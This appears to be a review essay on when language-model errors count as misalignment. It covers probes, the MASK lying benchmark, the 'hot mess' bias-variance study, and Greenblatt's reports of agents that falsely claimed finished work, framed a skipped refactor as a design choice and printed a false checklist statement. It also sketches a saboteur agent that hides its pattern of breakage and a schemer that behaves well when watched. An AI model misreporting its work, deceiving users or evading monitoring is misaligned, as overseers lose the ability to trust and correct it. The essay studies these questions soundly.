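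They then asked the known questions again in four settings that might cause errors. In the harshest, they first showed the model three other questions with wrong answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. In the mildest, they told the model to be factual and precise and gave one example. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the setting. Even the mildest setting produced errors on 4% to 12%. Llama, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

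A further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones. The two groups therefore need different remedies. It is less clear that the request for accuracy caused the corrections. Other wordings helped just as much, and the mildest setting had caused errors even though it included almost the same request. Any change of wording may simply give the model another chance at a question it usually gets right.

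Larger models also give wrong answers when they can supply the facts needed for the right one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidate answers, and separately asked them for the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. One version of Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, but chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors, while lacking both facts accounted for at most 5.5%.

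*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the direction of the original sentence. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, for instance, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

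The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. Recall was worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Much of what looks like ignorance of obscure facts may therefore be a failure of recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia. The passages may have held clues to some answers, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess.

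When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues compare the failure to recall a stored fact to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. We wouldn't normally accuse a person in that state of hiding the name, so the comparison matters for whether such errors count as misalignment.

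### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

Researchers have also looked for the right answer inside models that give the wrong one. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activity. They build one as follows:

1. They ask the model many questions with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong.
2. For each reply, they record the activity of one layer of the network at one token. This is a list of numbers, *h*, often several thousand long.
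3. They train the probe to predict the marks from these lists. A linear probe gives each number a weight and calculates P(right) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).
4. They test it on replies that it has not seen.

Here *w* · *h* is the sum of each number in *h* times its weight in *w*, *b* is a constant added to that sum, and σ again turns the total into a probability. Suppose *h* contains only the numbers 2 and −1, and training set the weights to 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant to −0.1. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, so the probe gives the reply a 73% chance of being right.

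Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. The most informative is the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Given one right and one wrong answer from a Mistral model to trivia questions, a probe on the answer token scored the right one higher 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong.

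*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures hidden knowledge by comparing ways of scoring a model's answers. For each question, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which a method scored the right answer higher. On average, a probe did 40% better, in relative terms, than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

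### Why a readable signal is not yet a belief

A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the model's answer. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't consult those bones when asked their age.

Some of a probe's success may come from its own training. Researchers show it which replies are right, and *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that it can learn the task instead of revealing what the model represents. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that accurate probes sometimes exploit the format of the questions. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task did poorly on tasks requiring other skills, which suggests that there is no single internal signal for truth. Probes may also detect something other than truth, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes as consistency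 with the majority of the training examples. If so, a probe could mark a widespread misconception as true.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide the most direct evidence against treating probes as lie detectors. They gave two models 12,293 factual statements to complete. Whenever a model was wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the error came from something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. A small change meant the model was drawing on little or nothing it had learned about the subject.

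For one of the models, Llama-3-8B, the standard detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating right answers from unconnected guesses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48 to 0.69 at separating right answers from errors based on an association. Training the model to decline to answer worked on 82% of the unconnected guesses but only 33% of the association errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They did not sort the errors by whether the model could have given the right answer to a different prompt, so their association errors probably include cases of both ignorance and failed recall.

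To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answers change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Gemma had to work out from prompts whether a value was 0 or 1 by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe recovered the value perfectly. But when the researchers altered the model's activity, the direction that was better for reading the value affected behaviour less than one that was worse for reading it.

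### Scoring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise, rather than with its internal representations, as probes do. Each of their 1,500 examples contains a factual claim and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance in a press statement. They also ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they take these to be the model's belief.

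Accuracy is whether the model's belief matches the facts, while honesty is whether what it says under pressure matches that belief. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues report that, of ten leading models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least, in 26.6%. They also report that models acknowledged their lies afterwards, so the false answers are unlikely to be failures of recall.

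Results have varied widely since then. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but about 45% for Code World Model, a score it describes as comparable to those of the other models tested. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), shifting a Llama model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The model was evidently capable of more honesty, but this result doesn't explain why it was dishonest without the intervention.

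"Lie" may be too strong for some of these cases. Ren and colleagues define lying as saying something one does not believe in order to make someone else believe it, but they build the intention into the scenario and do not check whether the model has it. Some prompts ask the model to write disinformation for others to read. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) argues that whether to write this is a question of harmlessness, not of honesty towards the user. A model that complies may still be completely honest with the user who asked.

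### Dung's four arguments

In 2023, Dung gave four reasons to think that a lack of ability did not explain ChatGPT's false statements or its offensive replies.

One of Dung's arguments is that the wanted output was no harder to produce than what ChatGPT wrote, since people can avoid racist remarks but often can't write as fluently as ChatGPT. This is convincing for offensive speech, because the model only has to leave the remark out. But a true answer requires a particular fact, and how hard that is to retrieve depends on the question, so what people find easy is a poor guide to what is easy for a model. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse, even though models did no worse on reversed questions when they could pick the answer from a list.

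Dung also argues that more capable systems sometimes behave worse because they are more capable. A strong model may learn that racist answers often follow certain questions, while a weaker one does not. For false statements, the best-known evidence came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated the misconceptions more often. According to Ren and colleagues, that trend has since reversed with even larger models.

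Their own results support Dung better. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the correlation with honesty may come from the scoring, because a weak model with no consistent belief can't be scored as contradicting it. Similarly, a model that has stored more facts has more facts to fail to recall, so an increase in recall failures need not mean that its aims have got worse.

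The third argument is that small changes to the prompt, such as asking the model to think step by step, improve its answers. Dung infers that the model already had the knowledge but was not trying to use it. Simhi and colleagues' results support the claim that the model had the knowledge, but not the claim that it wasn't trying. A hint can help someone remember a name they were already trying hard to remember, and step-by-step reasoning also gives the model more computation to work with. If lack of effort were the problem, asking the model to be factual should not have changed its answer from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox".

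Finally, Dung cites studies in which a model's internal representations matched the true answers better than its outputs did. Later work by Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. strengthened this evidence. But if a model never produces the right answer in 1,000 attempts, it seems more likely to be unable to turn an internal signal into words than unwilling to give the answer. For errors such as saying Obama was born in Chicago, there is often little sign that the model has a better answer.

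Dung considers the objection that ChatGPT was aligned because its designers had trained it to please human raters, and replies that the ratings were only a means to an end. That is a good reason to call pleasing raters the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that this goal caused any particular falsehood. A model can also give a false answer because it failed to recall the right one.

### When does a model err "knowingly"?

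*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, defines misalignment by what the system knows. Misalignment, according to its summary, means that the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". If the system did not know that its output would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend, the paper classes the harm as a mistake. The paper's first author, Rohin Shah, had previously defended Christiano's definition.

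One of their examples of misalignment is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong and that human checkers fail to catch. An example of a mistake is an AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Under this knowledge-based definition, a harmful lie of the kind MASK measures would be misalignment, and failing to recall a fact would be a mistake.

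According to a footnote, however, the definition relies on "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something". Under the full version, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. It is enough that someone could train a probe to detect the factor, even if the model cannot express it in words. An extrinsic reason lies outside the system and its training, as when an AI jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

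Shah and colleagues list sycophancy, deception and scheming as misalignment. They suggest that raters rewarded agreement in training, and that part of the model infers the user's opinion, which then influences the reply. They do not list hallucination. The closest case they discuss is an AI that took a sarcastic remark seriously and recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, which they class as a mistake.

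The short and full versions give different results for a model that says Obama was born in Chicago. The model answers this way because its training data led it to associate the two names. That association is inside the model, and no designer would accept it as grounds for naming a birthplace. Under the full version, the error is misalignment if it does harm, even though the model may contain no sign that the answer is false. The glue recommendation should also count, because failing to recognise sarcasm is a fault in the model. Shah and colleagues' own examples therefore fit the short version better.

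The short version requires evidence that the model registered the falsehood. A successful probe provides only part of that evidence and doesn't show why the model gave the answer. Even the full version requires the reason for an output, as well as the information available at the time.

### Verdicts on errors despite knowledge

Under the behavioural definition, a wrong answer is misalignment if the user wanted the truth, whether or not the model had the right answer. The definition is harder to apply to a misleading press statement that the user asked for, which is misaligned only if the wishes of the developer or of its readers also count.

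Under the motivational definition, failures of recall don't count as misalignment, because they can happen to any well-meaning assistant. Some lies may not count either. A model that misleads the public because its operator told it to is trying to do what the operator wants, so it is aligned with the operator in Christiano's sense, however dishonest it is. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that deceives its operator against the operator's wishes.

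For the interpretive definition, the pattern of errors matters. The description "it wants to continue the text plausibly" predicts both the answer "Chicago" and the extra errors after three wrong examples, just as it predicted Codex's bugs after buggy code. Those cases favour Dung's view. No goal helps predict why Llama switched to the Arctic fox, so Frankish's view of such errors as bad play fits at least as well. The description "it wants to follow its instructions" predicts many of the lies told under pressure, and whether that is the wrong goal depends on how obedient the designers want the model to be.

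The capability test comes closest to defining error despite knowledge as misalignment. The model can give the right answer, since it does so under another prompt, and it can easily tell that someone who asks a plain trivia question wants the truth. The test therefore counts the Arctic fox answer as misalignment, along with the deliberate lie. It is inconclusive about right answers that only a probe can find, because a model that ranks the right answer first may still be unable to give it.

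Under the short version of the knowledge-based definition, only harmful lies are misalignment. The full version also covers harmful errors that come from a bad association. It could even cover an invented birthday, because training that rewards guessing is also an intrinsic reason for error.

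## Inconsistent answers: systematic and random error

A model that usually gets a question right may get it wrong on the next attempt, even with the same prompt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of such errors as a clue to their cause. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. If its errors are scattered, it is probably not pursuing any goal when it makes them. The method is attractive for a system that may have no goals, because it requires only the system's answers.

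### Splitting error into bias and variance

Bias is error that stays the same across measurements, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, while variance is error that changes from one measurement to the next. Statisticians usually measure the two by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one trained model the same question repeatedly, so the variation comes from the random choice of tokens and, in some tests, from changing the examples shown before the question.

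For a multiple-choice question, we can write each reply as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let *y* be the list for the correct answer, *f* the list for one reply, and *m* the average of *f* over many replies. Then

average of ‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *m*‖² + average of ‖*m* − *f*‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. The left side is the error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 if its errors have no common direction.

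The table applies this to three invented models answering a question with four options, where A is correct.

| Replies | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 70% of the time, each other option 10% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Each wrong reply has an error of 2, because it differs from the correct list in two places. The third model is wrong 30% of the time, so its average error is 0.6. Its average reply is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which is 0.3 away from the correct list in one place and 0.1 away in three. The squared bias is therefore 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12, and the remaining 0.48 of the average error is variance.

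The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, which is possible because the score describes what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes. A high score does not mean that a model is erratic, though it is easy to misread it that way. The second model's answers vary more than the third's, even though the third has the higher score.

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. Their main results use logarithms instead of squares, and they report that both versions show the same trends.

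### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of examples. On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a program's tests passed after each attempted repair.

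The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the model reasoned about for longer on average. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Allowing a model more reasoning, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

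Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, while error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (random error).

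Averaging several answers reduces random error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. If we average four replies from the third model in the table, its variance drops from 0.48 to 0.12 and its error from 0.6 to 0.24. Averaging does not reduce the error of the model that always says B. Hägele and colleagues also point out that actions in the world are often irreversible, so averaging is of little use once an agent has deleted a database.

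### Misalignment or industrial accident?

Hägele and colleagues say that failures dominated by bias will look like misalignment, and failures dominated by variance like "industrial accidents". In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't regard such accidents as harmless, and they say developers should still worry about models that coherently pursue badly chosen goals they were trained for. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The second gap covers the danger of badly chosen goals, and ChatGPT's flattery would mostly belong to it.

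The contrast between misalignment and accident is partly a choice of words. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the 2026 paper's authors, proposed the "hot mess" theory in a 2023 essay, where he called a system misaligned whether it narrowly pursues a wrong goal or pursues no consistent goal. He was therefore using the broader reading of the motivational definition, while the paper's contrast uses the narrower one, which requires a rival aim.

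The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect accidents. A language model moves through a huge space of possible states as it writes, and only a vanishingly small share of systems that do this optimise a fixed goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies with an argument written by Claude that the share producing grammatical English is also vanishingly small, yet training finds such systems. One of the paper's authors answered that this was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property. That answer is fair, but it doesn't settle which property training produces first, and the experiment with small networks is only modest evidence on that.

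### Does the score measure inconsistency?

RobertM mainly objects that the paper first called its score "incoherence", which suggests a muddled mind. A system with a tiny amount of variance and a thousandth as much bias would count as highly incoherent while doing almost everything right. A co-author agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

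Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem when they made up sets of nine replies to a question and scored them with the paper's own code. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, the maximum, while one right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125. The logarithmic version produces these extremes because it assigns almost no bias to a question whose most common answer is correct. With squared error the scores would be 0.89 and 0.11, so changing the formula hardly helps.

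The problem can also create a false trend. Suppose a small model always gives the wrong answer, B, to one question and behaves like the third model in the table on another. Its total variance is 0.48 and its total error is 2.6, so its error-incoherence is 0.18. A larger model always gets the first question right and behaves the same as the small model on the second. Its error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, although its answers vary as much as the small model's.

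Graham and colleagues think this effect alone could explain the paper's findings about model size. They applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two replies to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models were therefore less erratic in the ordinary sense, even if the few errors they still made had less in common.

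This criticism is weaker against the result about reasoning length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, and lower accuracy tends to lower the score, yet the score rose. But the questions themselves may have caused the rise. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can do so for more. The experiments do not rule this out. A hard question can also lead nearly everyone to the same wrong answer, as trick questions do, so a commenter on RobertM's post went too far in calling the result trivial on the grounds that harder tasks obviously lead to more mistakes.

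### Consistent errors can be plain ignorance

Treating bias as a sign of misalignment assumes that a repeated error reveals a goal. RobertM objects that a system may be biased because it lacks the ability to do better, not because it is inclined to do something else. For example, the smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed their target because they couldn't follow the path. One author replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. This is true, but a tendency with that cause gives us no reason to infer a goal.

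The objection is strong for the kinds of question the paper mostly used. A model that always says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it associates the two names, has an error-incoherence of 0. A model whose training text contained a misprinted date would repeat the misprint just as consistently. Hägele and colleagues believe that badly specified rewards played no meaningful part in their tasks. If so, much of the bias they measured on GPQA and MMLU probably came from misconceptions and gaps in knowledge, and the comparison there is between two kinds of honest mistake. Their questions about shutdown are more relevant, because a consistent answer to them could reflect something like a preference.

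Ignorance can also produce scattered errors, such as the three wrong dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a model picks dates uniformly at random and we record which date it gives, its error-incoherence is 0.5. If we instead record only whether it answered or admitted ignorance, and count admitting ignorance as correct, the model makes the same error every time and its error-incoherence is 0. Kalai and colleagues describe a steady tendency to guess, which recording the dates partly hides. The split between bias and variance therefore depends on which features of a reply researchers record.

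### A steady aim can produce scattered errors

Scattered errors do not always mean that a system lacks a wrong goal, either. Suppose a coding agent wants to sabotage a program that has ten tests, and breaks a different one on each attempt so that nobody notices a pattern. Under the scoring used for SWE-bench, its average error is 0.1. Each test passes 90% of the time, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the error-incoherence is 0.9. The agent's errors therefore count as mostly random, although it has the same goal on every attempt.

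One of the paper's authors told RobertM that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people do not want. That holds if the researchers record the right outcome, which in the example is whether the agent broke anything, not which test failed. RobertM adds that a schemer might behave well while anyone was measuring it, and then neither term would reveal it.

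Some tasks reward unpredictability. A commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock soon loses. A perfect player's choices would vary from game to game, so scoring the choices instead of the results would show high variance.

Ordinary agents also combine steady plans with varying details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs. Only consistency in tool choice predicted success. Measuring the inputs alone would have made the agents seem much less consistent than they were in their tool choices.

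Another commenter defended the paper's inference for very capable systems. They argued that a system that is good at achieving things but has the wrong objective will find the best way to reach it, and has no reason to choose at random unless that works equally well. The argument is plausible, and it makes scattered errors some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing a wrong goal. The saboteur is an exception because breaking any test serves its purpose. The argument is also weaker for a system at the edge of its abilities. Its errors may scatter even if its goal is constant, just as a novice burglar may fail at a different lock every night.

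Graham and colleagues identify two further reasons why a coherent agent might vary its answers. The question may be ambiguous, or the agent may not care which answer it gives. They wrote 175 short questions meant to exclude both, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model sorted the replies into groups that no single agent could sincerely combine. If a share *p* of the replies falls into each group, the spread is

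*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

and *e* raised to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions. Twenty replies divided equally between two positions give exactly 2. The 16 commercial models averaged 1.06, and each took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

Models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour were much less consistent than ordinary chatbots. One of them, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Such models are standard examples of misalignment in research, so either inconsistency is compatible with misalignment or these models are poor examples of it. Graham and colleagues lean towards the second conclusion and doubt that the models can stand in for a coherently misaligned agent. Some of the inconsistency may be damage from the training, because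 the model trained on insecure code also lost 16 percentage points on school mathematics.

### When a new wording fixes the answer

The capability test and the variance reading often lead to opposite conclusions about the same errors. On the variance reading, the model in the table above that always answers B looks most like a system with a wrong goal. The capability test leaves its case undecided, because nobody has shown that it can answer A. The model that answers A 70% of the time looks accident-prone on the variance reading, but its wrong answers count as misalignment under the capability test, because it can evidently answer correctly and can detect that the user wants the correct answer.

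Suppose that rewording the question makes the wrong answers disappear. Under the capability test, this is further proof that the model had an ability it didn't use. Dung likewise took ChatGPT's improvement after a small change of prompt as a sign that it had not been trying. On the variance reading, an error that disappears so easily suggests that no goal was behind it. Both sides accept that the model could have done better, but they disagree about whether failing to use an ability is enough for misalignment or whether the system must also have been aiming at something else.

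Some of the conflict comes from whether researchers pool results from different prompts. If a model always answers A to one wording of a question and B to another, its error-incoherence is 0.5 when researchers mix the two wordings equally, but 0 when they look only at the second. Hägele and colleagues mixed ten sets of examples in their multiple-choice tests, so an error that one set reliably caused could appear as variance. Similarly, pooling clean and buggy prompts would make Codex's consistent response to buggy code look partly like noise.

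Graham and colleagues separate the two sources of variation. They asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, with 20 replies to each version. If *G* is the position a reply takes and *V* is the version of the question, the total spread is

*H*(*G*) = *I*(*G*; *V*) + *H*(*G* | *V*)

The first term on the right is the variation associated with the wording, and the second is the variation that remains when the wording is fixed. One question was whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker, and its versions included one from a user who hoped the answer was yes and one from a user who hoped it was no. Every commercial model held a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Among the models whose answers varied noticeably, the variation under a fixed wording was several times larger than the variation associated with the wording.

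Wording matters far more when a question has no settled answer. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem that set personal risk against the interest of a group. Two versions were logically equivalent, but the models chose the second option 4.3% of the time when the wording stressed the individual's risk and 68.8% of the time when it stressed cooperation. Such a large shift is systematic, but it isn't obviously the result of a wrong goal, because the models may have taken the emphasis as a hint about what the person asking cared about.

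A single answer corrected after rewording the question therefore proves little. If a model is right 70% of the time under both wordings, the new wording did nothing and the correction was luck. If the rate rises from 10% to 95%, the wording made a difference. If the errors under the old wording were spread over several options, that wording was probably confusing. If they were all the answer the user seemed to hope for, we have evidence of an aim to please as well as of an unused ability, and the two approaches would agree.

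### Inconsistent values

Preferences, unlike questions of fact, usually have no correct answer against which to measure bias. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) instead tested whether a model's preferences were consistent with one another. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that differed in how much they had of one desirable feature. To give an invented example, a ladder about a threatened bird might run from surviving in a single zoo to thriving across its old range. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that likes the bird's recovery should choose it at least as often when the recovery is more complete.

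Across 16 model configurations, the choices followed this rule in only 59.5% of cases on average. The models recognised the order of the ladders, preferring the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. But many chose the better version less often than the worse one when each was paired with the same alternative.

Larger models were not always more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25.3% of the time, Mini 54.1% and the full GPT-5.4 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

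The rule is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Most of the choices did rise with the quality of the outcome, and a steadily rising curve fitted them well. The rule is also too lenient in one respect, since a model that ignored the ladder would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but on average its choices changed little from one step to the next. Indifference may also explain some reversals, since a model that must choose between two things it does not care about may be influenced by anything. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when one was available.

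These findings limit what anyone can say about "the model's values". Trhlik and colleagues found that the task a model was doing shifted its preferences far more than paraphrasing, the order of the options or random sampling did. A model may therefore look consistent in a test that only rewords the question, but rank outcomes differently when it writes a news article. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that the way researchers ask also changes how much people say they would pay for something, so a fair test would compare models with people. People are still thought to have values despite such results, even though those values do not settle every choice.

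### How the definitions treat inconsistency

Under the behavioural definition, a wrong answer is misalignment if somebody wanted the right one, whether or not the model repeats it. Variation is not itself a fault. A novelist who asks for an opening line ten times probably wants ten different ones, while a tenant who asks the same question about a lease twice wants the same answer.

A model that is trying to help can still make scattered errors when a task is hard, so under the motivational definition those errors are not a sign of misalignment. If the model has no aims, whether the errors count as misalignment again depends on whether misalignment requires a rival aim. A repeated error is misalignment only if a wrong aim explains it better than ignorance does.

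Error-incoherence is most useful for the interpretive definition, because attributing a goal to a system does little to predict errors that follow no pattern. When errors do follow a pattern, the interpreter must still ask whether a wrong goal would predict them better than a false belief would. The saboteur example shows that the pattern may appear only when someone looks at the right feature of the behaviour.

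The capability test counts occasional slips as misalignment but not pure guessing, even when some of the guesses are right. The test does not settle whether a constant error is misalignment until someone finds a prompt or light fine-tuning that corrects it.

The short version of the knowledge-based definition counts a random slip as a mistake rather than misalignment. The full version probably also excludes purely random errors, since no system could predict which token a random draw will select. But if an irrelevant change of wording reliably causes a harmful error, that error has a predictable source inside the model, and the full version would count it as misalignment.

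## Agents that overstate their work

An agent here is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and editing files, and then tells the user what it did. The errors in these reports mostly make the work look better than it is, whereas random errors would make some reports too modest and others too generous. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this pattern is misalignment. Sam Marks of Anthropic, first author on *The Persona Selection Model*, wrote a long reply.

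Greenblatt disputed the belief, common among AI company employees, that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) had called most current models "pretty well aligned" while remaining worried about future ones. The belief Greenblatt disputed is about what models are trying to do, as in the motivational definition, but Greenblatt's main evidence is about behaviour. Much of the dispute concerns how to infer what models are trying to do from how they behave.

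### What the agents did

Greenblatt mostly used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on large tasks that are hard to check automatically. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of a task undone and then said it had finished. It was most likely to skip the harder parts and those where a gap would not be obvious. It reported at length on what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out the rest. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Greenblatt almost never saw a model say it might have done something badly.

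Yet the models usually admitted the problem when asked, typically answering "did you complete the full instructions?" with an immediate no. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, though one case comes close. To stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early, Greenblatt set up the software so that the model could finish only by printing a statement that it had completed a checklist. The model sometimes printed the statement when it had not completed the checklist.

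These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt says that how they used the models probably made the problems more common. The agents often ran for a long time without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their abilities. The post is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it.

### A refactoring that did not happen

In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to refactor a program, which means reorganising its code. The program had to become asynchronous, so that it could work on one job while waiting on another, and it had to allow interruptions at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and included testing them.

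It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It did not add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked how the program now worked, the model did not mention the missing parts, but when asked whether it had carried out the refactoring, it answered that it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did only part of this and again did not report that the work was incomplete.

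The agent's report was misleading because it presented a failure to do the main job as a design choice. The phrase about backward compatibility was not a hallucination, since the old functions did remain and keeping them can be useful.

Lack of ability may explain some of the failure, since the model did not finish the conversion even after a direct instruction. Greenblatt suggests other causes too. The tests used the old functions, and training may have penalised models for changing tests or making them fail. New tests might also have revealed that the asynchronous code did not work.

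The model's admission suggests that it could have written an accurate report, but the wording of the question weakens this evidence. Asking whether a model "actually" did something hints that it didn't, and models often answer in line with such hints. Greenblatt also noticed that models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a sign that issues existed. A better test would be to ask the same question about both finished and unfinished work. If the model answered correctly in both cases, it could tell them apart, though it might still have noticed what was missing only when the question made it check.

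### Many habits or one goal?

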